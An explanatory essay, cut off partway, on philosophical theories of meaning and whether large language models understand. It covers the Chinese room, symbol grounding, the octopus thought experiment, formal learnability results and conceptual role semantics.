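# Do language models understand? Functionalist and externalist theories of meaning, and what they tell us about dangerous behavior

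## What is in dispute when people ask whether a language model understands

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Because these systems converse fluently, solve hard mathematical problems and operate other software, people ask whether they understand any of the language they use. Philosophers developed theories of meaning long before such programs existed, and those theories imply conflicting answers.

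*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone whose only praise for a colleague is that he is always on time. A current model can infer that the speaker does not think highly of him. One person will say the model obviously understood the remark, since it drew the right inference, and another will say it cannot have, since it has never had a colleague. The two may agree about everything the model does and will do. Often they are using the word "understand" to answer different questions, and separating those questions takes some background on language models.

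### How developers make a chatbot

A language model is an artificial neural network: layers of simple units with connections between them, where each connection has a numerical strength, its weight. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models use a design known as the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism updates each token's vector with information from the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both animals and sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end the network gives a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

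P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

In the first phase, pretraining, developers run the network over a body of text that often contains trillions of words. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate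 steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that fine-tuning alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so this later training is not a polite mask over an unchanged core, as people sometimes picture it. He also points out that a program can treat some of the model's outputs as commands, such as a web search or a database query, carry them out, and put the results into the next prompt. A model in such a loop is an agent. It can steer a long series of actions, although each step is still a prediction of the next token.

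People often argue that a system built to predict words can do nothing else. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. People who argue this way overlook the later training and mistake the goal that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Natural selection favors reproduction, for example, but animals do more than reproduce. Exposing the fallacy does not show that models do anything deeper. To find out, one has to examine the trained model.

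### Activations, probes and interventions

Researchers can look inside a language model for representations of the world. The model's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, change with every input. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for these representations in the activations, as does most of the interpretability research that philosophers cite.

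A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model keeps track of grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", it should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. The researchers run many sentences through the model, label each by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to recover the label from the activations alone. A linear probe computes

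w · x + b

where x is the vector of activations, w is a direction that the probe has learned and b is an offset. A positive score means "plural", a negative one "singular". If the probe does well on sentences it has not met before, the activations carry the information.

The model may still not use this information. To find out, researchers change the activations and watch the output. If erasing the information about grammatical number, and as little else as possible, makes the model choose wrong verb forms, the model was relying on it. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When they held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge (Beckmann and Queloz 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of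 Understanding in Large Language Models*). Other teams have used probes and interventions to find the state of the board inside a small network that learned from transcripts of the game Othello.

Both methods have limits. A probe can detect something that merely accompanies its target. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to identify true statements, and the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Experiments can show that a state carries information about the bridge and affects what the model writes, but even better experiments cannot alone establish that the state represents the bridge. A state that represents the bridge must be able to represent it wrongly, and as Millière and Buckner argue, we need a theory to determine what would count as wrong.

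### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Golden Gate Bridge is orange." Philosophers use *content* for what a word, sentence or internal state means or is about, and *reference* for the relation between a word or state and the thing in the world that it picks out. We can use these terms to ask four questions about the chatbot's sentence.

One question is whether a language model's words refer to things in the world. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two cases. In the first, ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and they have said nothing about anyone. In the second, a friend, Luke, texts the same sentence, and he has said something false about the mathematician Peano, because the proof was Gödel's. Mandelkern and Linzen ask which case a model's output resembles.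 They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

Another question is whether anything inside the model has content. Someone can accept that the model's words have meaning and still deny that its internal states do. The words of the sentence about the bridge refer to things when they are printed in a guidebook, but no states in the paper keep track of bridges. The book has only *derived* meaning, which comes from the people who write and read it. *Original* meaning is meaning that a system has by itself. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether language models can have original meaning, which does not depend on outside interpretation. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding" and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing it represents, matters here.

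To believe that the bridge is orange, or to intend to tell the user so, a model needs more than states with content. The needle of a fuel gauge arguably represents how full the tank is, but no one thinks the gauge believes anything. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world. They argue that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they call the evidence for those dispositions inconclusive, since it is suggestive when models play games but less so elsewhere.

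Someone can believe a claim without understanding it, as when a pupil accepts E = mc² on her teacher's word but understands almost nothing about it. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three levels: connecting the many descriptions of one thing under a single concept, connecting concepts into facts about the world, and finding the principle that ties many facts together. On this account understanding comes in degrees, and a model may have it for one task while relying on memorized fragments for another. That seems closer to ordinary usage than a yes-or-no answer. It also means that "the model understands" is not very informative unless we add what it understands and how well.

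So a yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next, though some philosophers think a no to a later question can imply a no to an earlier one. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". Whether she has spoken of an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on which she meant. They argue that any string of marks has endless possible interpretations, that speakers' intentions and other attitudes are needed to settle on one, and that language models lack such attitudes. If they are right, the chatbot's sentence about the bridge has no meaning, even if it is useful to a tourist.

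Others think reference requires less. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch thinks a model's design, which makes it carry past usage forward, can take the place of an intention to refer, and Pepp thinks mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a word's reference. So the four questions are distinct, but philosophers disagree about whether they are independent.

A fifth question is whether the model is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the model. Many people do not separate this question from the other four. In one survey of American adults, 67% attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. Millière and Buckner argue that even if systems built on language models have a limited form of agency, this does not imply that they are conscious. They report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models probably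 are not. The usual reasons concern the brain's feedback loops, its ways of sharing information between subsystems, or living metabolism, none of which determines whether a model's words refer to things such as bridges.

### Functionalism and externalism

A *theory of content*, which philosophers also call a "metasemantics", explains what gives a word or state its content. Two terms recur in the debate about these theories, and people often mistake them for rival answers to one question.

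Functionalists hold that a mental state's *functional role* makes it the kind of state it is. This role is the pattern of causes and effects that connects the state to inputs, outputs and other states. For example, seeing wet streets tends to cause the belief that it is raining, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, tends to make a person take an umbrella. On this view, any state that plays this role is the belief that it is raining, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

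Externalists hold that content depends partly on things outside the system, such as its surroundings, its history or its community. The standard illustration is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her twin on Twin Earth could have been the same internally, apart from the water in their bodies, and yet her "water" would have referred to H₂O and her twin's to XYZ. Content that can differ between internal duplicates in this way is called *wide*, and content that duplicates always share, because internal states alone fix it, is called *narrow*.

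Suppose both speakers believe that the glass in front of them holds what they call water. A functionalist can say that each speaker's state is a belief because it makes a thirsty person reach for the glass. An externalist can explain why the two beliefs concern different liquids. These explanations are compatible because functionalism here concerns what makes a state a belief, while externalism concerns the belief's content, or what it is about. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly tie belief to dispositions to act, and for content they turn to theories that appeal to information, causes and selection.

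Functionalism conflicts with externalism if it says that functional role alone determines content and counts only causes and effects inside the system. The twins in the Twin Earth thought experiment must then mean the same thing by "water", which externalists deny. The same conflict arises over two copies of a language model with identical weights but different histories.

### Søgaard's map of the positions

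Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) divides the debate by four yes-or-no questions. Does a language model have inferential semantics, a grasp of how pieces of text relate, such as that "she bought a car" implies "she bought a vehicle"? Does it have referential semantics because its internal organization mirrors the world? Does it have referential semantics because of external causes, such as the texts it learned from and the people who wrote them? Or do external causes give referential semantics only to chatbots, because chatbots have learned from people's responses?

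Four such choices allow 16 combinations, and Søgaard finds defenders for five. John Searle, who imagined a man following rules for Chinese symbols he cannot read, denies that programs have any semantics, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny that models can learn meaning from text alone. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) side with them in *Why machines do not understand*, a reply to earlier work by Søgaard. Piantadosi and Hill grant models inference but not reference. Pavlick, like Søgaard in that earlier work, also grants them reference on the basis of their internal structure, while Cappelen and Dever, and Mandelkern and Linzen, do so on the basis of external history. Butlin grants reference only to chatbots, and Søgaard places Coelho Mollo and Millière with him. Søgaard now defends a sixth combination.

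| Position | Inference | Reference from internal causes | Reference from external causes | External reference for chatbots only | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No semantics | no | no | no | no | Searle; Bender and Koller; Landgrebe and Smith |
| Inference only | yes | no | no | no | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Internal reference | yes | yes | no | no | Pavlick; Søgaard's earlier papers |
| External reference | yes | no | yes | no | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen |
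| Chatbots only | yes | no | no | yes | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Combined | yes | yes | yes | no | Søgaard |

Søgaard concedes in a footnote that the last two choices arguably exclude each other, since if language models in general get reference from outside, chatbots cannot be the only ones that have it. Removing the four combinations in which both answers are yes reduces the 16 to 12.

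He begins his case for the combined view by arguing that models are too small to memorize all their training text, so they must generalize. He suspects that those who deny them any semantics mostly disagree with the "inference only" camp about the word "syntax". As evidence for internal reference, he cites experiments in which researchers could match the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary because the vectors in the two models had similar geometry. He objects that a purely external view is too permissive, since a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow periods would count as understanding if its training text had the right history. He also objects that, under the "chatbots only" view, two identical copies of a model could differ in whether they understand. He concludes that internal structure naturally fixes the reference of some words, such as those for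 colors, while external chains fix the reference of others, such as proper names.

Søgaard claims evidence only for a "weak" form of internal reference, which relates words to some representation of the world, such as the vectors of an image model. "Strong" reference would relate words to the world itself. A skeptic who doubts that the chatbot's words refer to the actual bridge can therefore accept weak reference and still have that doubt.

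Some rows of the table are also compatible with each other. Søgaard uses "having semantics" for words with content, internal states with content, and understanding. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only about words, and don't claim decisive proof even there. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss internal states, and find the case stronger for fine-tuned models, mainly because training on human preferences can select states for their contribution to factually accurate answers. One could accept both views and hold that a base model's words already refer, but that its internal states begin to represent the world only with later training.

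## The Chinese room and the claim that text alone cannot give meaning

The best-known argument that programs understand nothing is much older than language models. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories, using a stored "script" of what usually happens in a restaurant. When a man in a story is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying, readers infer that he did not eat it. Schank's programs could draw inferences of this kind. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands stories and explains how people understand them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

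### A man who follows rules

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He cannot read Chinese, but people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols with other symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the symbols he passes back answers. The English rules are the program. In time, his Chinese answers become as good as a native speaker's, and as good as the answers he gives to questions about English stories. Yet he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones. Since he has everything a computer gets from running the program, Searle concludes that the computer does not understand Chinese either.

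The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists several forerunners. One is "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbors for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Searle instead gives all the work to one person, who can tell us that he understood none of it.

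Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, reduced the argument to three premises:

1. Computer programs are formal. They specify operations on symbols without regard to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about the last election is about the election.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.

Searle concluded that programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. This is narrower than the claim that computers cannot think. He regarded brains as machines and accepted that we can describe a brain as a computer, so in a trivial sense some computers do think. He denied that anything thinks just because it runs the right program.

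The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland reject it because, according to notes in the MIT Open Learning Library, it is not obviously true. The Churchlands compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light cannot be electromagnetic. Searle replied that electromagnetic waves cause things, while formal symbols can cause only the next step of the program.

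He had a second argument for the premise. Suppose the man in the room decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while a woman looking through the window takes them for stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols favors one reading over the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about strings of marks. This argument does not depend on what the man understands, so some objections to the story do not apply to it. Its weakness is that a computer's symbols are also physical states with causes and effects, and these might favor one reading even if the symbols' shapes do not.

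### Four replies and Searle's answers

Many critics dispute the support for the third premise. They grant that the man understands no Chinese but point out that he is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. According to this "systems reply", the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

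That answer assumes that if the man lacks an ability, every part of him lacks it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Jack Copeland, who notes that when someone catches a cricket ball, modules in the brain may solve equations that the catcher could not. Cole imagines asking the room in Chinese how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. The answers would not describe Searle. If anyone understands those questions, it is someone with a different history and different opinions, whom the running program creates much as a games console creates a character.

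Searle anticipated the idea of two minds in one head. He replied that the English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But his critics deny that the Chinese part knows only this, so he cannot assume it. He also warned that if a program with suitable inputs and outputs is enough for understanding, then stomachs understand too, because we can describe digestion as information processing. This is unconvincing, since stomachs do not answer questions in Chinese. Still, the critics' main evidence that the system understands is the quality of its answers, and Searle designed his example to put such evidence in doubt. The systems reply shows that he has not proved the third premise, but it does not show that the premise is false.

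People who offer the "robot reply" can accept all three premises. They agree that a program alone is not enough, so they propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, which would causally connect its symbols to hamburgers and other things. Searle responds by imagining himself in the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Jerry Fodor objected that a little man in the head may be the wrong kind of causal connection, and that its failure doesn't show that every kind would fail.

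The two sides also mean different things by content. *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers, 1992) points out that Searle means narrow content. Searle thinks that if he were a brain in a vat, he could have exactly the mental states he has now, though most of his beliefs would be false. A camera cannot supply content of that kind. Externalists think the camera can still help give the symbols their reference, whether or not anyone inside the robot knows about it. So Searle's answer works only for readers who already agree that the content in question is narrow.

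The "brain simulator reply" is an objection to the third premise. Suppose the program reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story. According to the reply, form of that kind would surely be enough. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the right Chinese answer comes out. He finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand.

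Here the man's ignorance no longer supports the argument, because he is only turning taps. We have to rely on the intuition that plumbing cannot understand, and a similar intuition counts against brains. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine as big as a mill and said that a visitor walking around inside would find only parts pushing on one another. In an awkward intermediate case, surgeons replace the neurons of a patient, Otto, one at a time with artificial ones that respond just as the old ones did. Otto still talks as before, and it is hard to say when he stops understanding.

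Searle's better argument is that a simulation is not the real thing. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulated stomach doesn't digest pizza. But a computer that simulates a chess player makes real moves in a real game. Searle's analogy will persuade us only if we already think that understanding is more like digestion than like chess.

According to the "other minds reply", we know that other people understand only from their behavior, so we should judge a computer by the same standard. This challenges how we apply the second premise. Searle answered briefly that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out. These questions do differ, and his answer works against anyone who thinks understanding is just the ability to pass a conversational test. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular machine understands. By 2010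 he was describing the room as a demonstration about consciousness as well as intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. If understanding requires consciousness, and two speakers can behave alike when only one is conscious, then we could not learn from any conversation which of them understands.

### The causal powers of brains

If a program is not what makes Searle understand English, something else about him must be. His answer is that brains cause minds through their biochemistry. For example, one kind of thirst occurs when a peptide, angiotensin II, makes neurons fire in the hypothalamus. He expected understanding to depend on the brain's chemistry, just as lactation and photosynthesis depend on theirs. Adding "brains cause minds" as a fourth premise, Searle concludes that anything else that produces a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. Similarly,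 an electric motor must match a gasoline engine's power to drive a car as fast, though it works differently. Searle considered it an empirical question whether silicon or the insides of Martians have the right powers.

This makes Searle's view non-functionalist. He thinks a system of water pipes, or of beer cans powered by windmills, could reproduce the whole functional role of a belief without having the belief, because pipes and cans do not do what neurons do. He even accused his opponents of dualism because they separate the mind from any particular kind of matter. His remark about the brain in a vat shows that he is not an externalist either.

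Searle never identifies which of the brain's powers matter. We can't measure understanding the way we measure a motor's output. Steven Pinker suspects the relevant powers lie in the pattern of connections among neurons, which a computer could share. Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, asks whether Searle means the brain's capacity to track the structure of the world, its capacity to monitor itself, or its capacity for experience. Searle's answer would change what we should look for in a machine.

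Other critics say that Searle overlooks the difference between a program on a shelf and a program that is running. Chalmers parodied the argument: recipes are formal, form is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle replies that supporters of strong AI cannot appeal to the physical properties of the hardware, because they say that hardware does not matter. That works against anyone who thinks an abstract program has a mind, but a functionalist can say that a program describes a causal organization and that any hardware running it has that organization. Searle then needs a reason to think that organization is the wrong sort of causal power, and the intuition about water pipes is not a strong one.

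Searle's view implies that no machine understands a sentence merely because it computes the right next token. The view leaves open that the machine's chips might produce understanding for some other reason, though he considered conscious computers of that sort scientifically out of the question. In 2014 he extended his reasoning to argue that machines without beliefs or desires could not set out to destroy us.

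### When nobody writes the rulebook

The rulebook was a fair picture of software in 1980, when programmers wrote rules for handling separate symbols. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, whose weights come from training. Kim argues that the Chinese room persuades people largely because it relies on an outdated image of the machinery. He thinks it becomes much less persuasive when we replace the rulebook, whereas the trolley problem, in which someone must choose between one death and five, is just as hard if we replace the trolley with a self-driving car.

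He finds two assumptions in the image: that a designer has fixed the rules in advance, and that the symbols have no relations to one another except those the rules state. His counterexample is a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms that was in neither its training data nor its design. He also cites evidence that language models form internal maps of the things their texts describe.

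The second assumption is that nothing in the room has information about the kind of material it is processing. Kim relies on experiments by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, who added the activity pattern for a concept such as "telescopes" to a running model and checked whether the model reported it. The most capable model did so in about 20% of trials under the best settings, well above its rate for random patterns. But Song and colleagues tested 21 open models and found no sign that a model's answers about language predict its own probabilities better than another model's answers do. The evidence on this assumption is therefore much weaker than on the first.

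Kim grants that the formal argument may survive all this, and Searle had already offered a reply in 1990. He replaced the room with a "Chinese gym", where many people who speak only English act as the units of a neural network and produce correct Chinese answers without understanding them. He added that a single person can do, one step at a time, any computation that a network does in parallel. A language model's weights are numbers, so a person with enough paper and time could also do all of its multiplications by hand. Training is an algorithm too, so the same person could start from random weights and carry out the learning by hand. They would end up with a rulebook that nobody had written, and they would still know no Chinese. The first premise therefore holds for learned programs as well as written ones.

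Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, considers this extension fallacious. The objection to the original room seems even stronger here. No neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, so the fact that no person in the gym understands Chinese is little evidence about whether the gym as a whole understands it.

Learning makes more difference to the third premise. Chalmers observes that in the older kind of AI, the symbols a program manipulates are also the things that are supposed to have meaning. A programmer may label a symbol ELEPHANT, but the program would run equally well if the label were APPLE. A neural network operates on single units and connections, which mean nothing by themselves, while the candidates for meaning are patterns of activity across many units. The internal structure of these patterns affects what the network does, and swapping the patterns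 for "elephant" and "dog" would break the system. Chalmers therefore proposes a weaker premise, which allows networks to escape the argument: formal operations at one level are never enough for content *at the same level*.

Chalmers also claims a counterexample to Searle's stronger version. Neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals without regard to meaning, and physical laws govern everything they do, yet brains have content. Searle can answer that a brain obeys physical laws without being merely formal, because its chemistry has causal powers that no program has. Chalmers calls anything that follows rules "syntactic", while Searle uses the word only for what we define by form alone. The example does show that mindless steps at a low level are compatible with meaning at a higher one, which makes the picture of a man shuffling symbols much less persuasive, but it does not show that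 the higher level in a language model has any content.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* makes a bolder claim, that language models have refuted the argument. The essay describes a graph that places animals by deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A language model learns a similar map with thousands of dimensions, on which "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". The essay says this is a kind of semantics, and that models that also take in images connect the word "apple" with actual apples. But Searle answered the point about cameras in 1980, and the man in the robot's head could do the arithmetic for the images too without understanding them. The learned map is a reason to doubt that form and content are as separate as the third premise requires, though someone who accepts the premise will say the map is just more form.

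Asking a chatbot whether it understands language does not settle the question. In 2024 ChatGPT told a questioner that it understood English words, then soon afterwards agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Both views are common in the text that such models learn from.

### Harnad's Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's objection into a problem that engineers might solve. Harnad imagined having to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition would lead you to more words to look up, and you would never reach what any of them means. He called this a merry-go-round. Someone who already has a language might still learn Chinese this way by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world, as people do when they decipher ancient scripts, but someone learning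 a first language this way would have nothing to draw on.

Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" is to explain how a system's symbols could have original and not just derived meaning. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains his argument that symbols cannot all get this meaning from combinations of other symbols, so some must get it from a relation to the world. In his proposal for how they do so, described in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), the system first forms "iconic" representations, analog copies of the patterns that objects project onto its senses. It then reduces these to "categorical" representations, which keep what distinguishes one category from another. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and combining them gives the rest of the language. A child who has learned to recognize horses and stripes can learn from words alone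 that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

Harnad was thus more hopeful than Searle. *The Vector Grounding Problem* adds that Harnad was criticizing only symbolic AI, which he hoped to repair by combining it with neural networks, while Searle's argument also applies to neural networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a version of the grounding problem arises again for the vectors inside language models.

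*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed because it assumes, as early AI did, that thinking consists of manipulating ready-made internal symbols. Chalmers objects that "symbol" can mean either an item that a program manipulates or an item that represents something, and only the second kind needs grounding. This correction is fair, and it means nobody has to find a meaning for each weight in a network. But Harnad's question still applies to whatever in the network represents a horse, if anything does.

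A dictionary is also a poor stand-in for the text that language models learn from, which includes recipes, quarrels and reports by people who were looking at the things they described. Søgaard cites researchers who matched the vocabularies of two languages by geometry alone, which suggests that a large body of text narrows the possible interpretations far more than Harnad's picture implies. But matching Chinese words with English ones helps only a learner who already knows what the English words mean.

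### The octopus on the telegraph line

Thirty years after Harnad, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). By "form" they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. By "meaning" they mean a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, then meaning is a set of pairs:

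M ⊆ E × I

Understanding an utterance means getting from the expression to the intent behind it. A model that learns from text alone is given only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related, and they illustrate this with a story.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because A assumes the replies are meaningful and supplies the meaning herself. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks how B's version turned out. The octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it may still pass for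 B by sending the kind of praise B used to send. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, which would show A that she is not talking to B.

This story combines two claims. The first is a prediction that a learner exposed only to form will fail when a new situation requires knowledge about things. The second is a thesis about meaning, that the octopus means nothing even when it succeeds, as it does with small talk.

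One objection to the formal step is that a learner who sees only expressions may still have evidence about intents, because what people write depends on what they want to say and on how the world is. People often infer hidden causes from their effects. How much a learner can infer this way depends on the text and the learner, and we can't determine it in advance from a definition of meaning.

Others reject the definition. Piantadosi and Hill argue that much of meaning consists in relations among concepts, which the octopus could learn from the messages on the cable. Mandelkern and Linzen's view suggests that the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts because of how A and B use the word, even if the octopus could never recognize one. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from data that link form to the world, so their argument does not cover models that also learn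 from images.

Their second example is a system trained on many Java programs, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run one. They argue that it should fail because nothing in the code shows what running it does. But real code often contains tests, and a line asserting that 2 + 3 equals 5 reveals something about what "+" means.

### A formal limit on learning from assertions

William Merrill and colleagues worked out how much a learner can get from such lines in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They give the learner an idealized source of assertions. It may ask, for any two expressions and any context, whether the two have the same value there, and it always gets a true answer. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ. One procedure, μ, asks its questions and turns each expression into a representation. A second procedure,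 δ, must then compare two representations without asking anything further. The learner succeeds if, for every pair of expressions and every context,

δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = yes exactly when ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧

In some languages, such as simple arithmetic, every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues call these languages strongly transparent and prove that the learner can always succeed with them. To represent an expression, μ goes through all expressions in a fixed order and picks the first with the same value. If "5" is the first expression with its value, μ represents both "2 + 3" and "4 + 1" as "5", and δ only has to check whether two representations are identical.

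The method fails when values depend on context, as the value of "x + 1" depends on how the program has defined x. The proof uses a family of small programming languages that differ only in the value of one hidden number. The first procedure, μ, has to stop after finitely many questions. If the hidden number is large enough, none of those questions will distinguish the language from another in which the number is infinite, so μ produces the same representations for both. But in some contexts, some expressions are equal in one language and not in the other, so δ must be wrong about one of them, and no single method works for the whole family.

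The negative result gives Bender and Koller some support, but less than it first seems. Natural languages do depend on context everywhere, as with words like "I" and "here". But the theorem only rules out a single method that never errs on any language in the family, and speakers of English make errors too. For any one language in the family, a perfect method exists, with the right number built in. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2023) later trained language models on artificial languages, some with fixed values for expressions and some with values that varied with context. The models learned which expressions were equivalent when values were fixed and did worse when they varied, which is a difference of degree.

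The positive result also has limits. Ordinary writers do not answer every question a learner might ask, and they seldom state what everyone knows. The learner also learns only which expressions have the same value. Like someone who has mastered Harnad's dictionary, it could learn that "coconut" and "fruit of the coconut palm" always have the same value and still be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit.

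### The bear in 2026

In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and got useless replies. A leading chatbot in 2026 gives advice that A could act on, such as backing away without running, making herself look large and keeping the longer stick between herself and the bear. It also finds faults in the catapult's design and estimates how far a coconut will fly. The octopus story was wrong as a forecast of what systems that learn mostly from text would be unable to do.

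One defense of the argument is that current models, unlike the octopus, also learn from images, human ratings and the results of running programs. That is true, but ChatGPT could already handle questions of this kind when OpenAI released it in 2022, and it worked only with text then. It had learned from human ratings, so it is not a pure test of learning from text alone, but those ratings gave it no contact with the things its words refer to, such as bears.

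Another defense is that the octopus overheard two people chatting, while a language model has learned from survival guides. This probably explains much of the difference. But it replaces a limit in principle on what can be learned from text with a limit that depends on the amount and kind of text a learner has. It also does not easily explain how current models can solve mathematical and programming problems whose solutions nobody had written down.

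Bender and Koller can also keep the thesis and drop the prediction. They could say that A supplies the meaning of the advice about the bear, just as she did with the small talk. This is consistent, but it defeats the purpose of the story, which was to use the bear to expose a lack of meaning that small talk had hidden. If a perfect answer about the bear would reveal nothing either, then the thesis rests on the definition of meaning and on the claim that text cannot teach the relation described in that definition.

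Searle was in that position from the start, because he assumed that the answers from his room would be flawless. His argument therefore does not depend on how well chatbots perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that "real" understanding would then be undetectable and irrelevant to anything we use language for. Searle could accept that it would be undetectable. He thought that we know from our own case what it is to understand a sentence, and that a machine either understands in that sense or does not, even if nobody outside can tell.

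## Meaning as functional role inside the system

Many functionalists hold that the right arrangement of formal steps gives a system's symbols meaning, a claim Searle denied. Their theory is usually called "conceptual role semantics", and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, many philosophers see it as the main rival to theories that start from truth or reference. If, as the theory says, a state gets its content from its effects on other states, researchers can learn what a language model's states mean through experiments that trace those effects inside the network.

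### How a role fixes a content

*Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) identifies the meaning of a representation with its role in an agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes what the representation would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does. It excludes effects unrelated to reasoning. For example, happy thoughts may strengthen the immune system, but that effect is not part of their meaning. Block's earlier *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) compares this role to the culinary role of herring, which includes whatever about herring affects human dining but not whether they sometimes amuse penguins.

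Suppose a system has an internal state, V, that it can combine with its states for particular objects. V is the concept "vehicle" if it has connections such as these:

- When the system sees a bus or a truck, it tends to conclude that the thing is V.
- When it learns that something is a car, it tends to conclude that the thing is V, and when it learns that something is not V, it tends to conclude that the thing is not a car.
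- When it accepts that something is V, it tends to expect that the thing can carry people or goods.
- When it wants to move a piano across town, it starts looking for something that is V.

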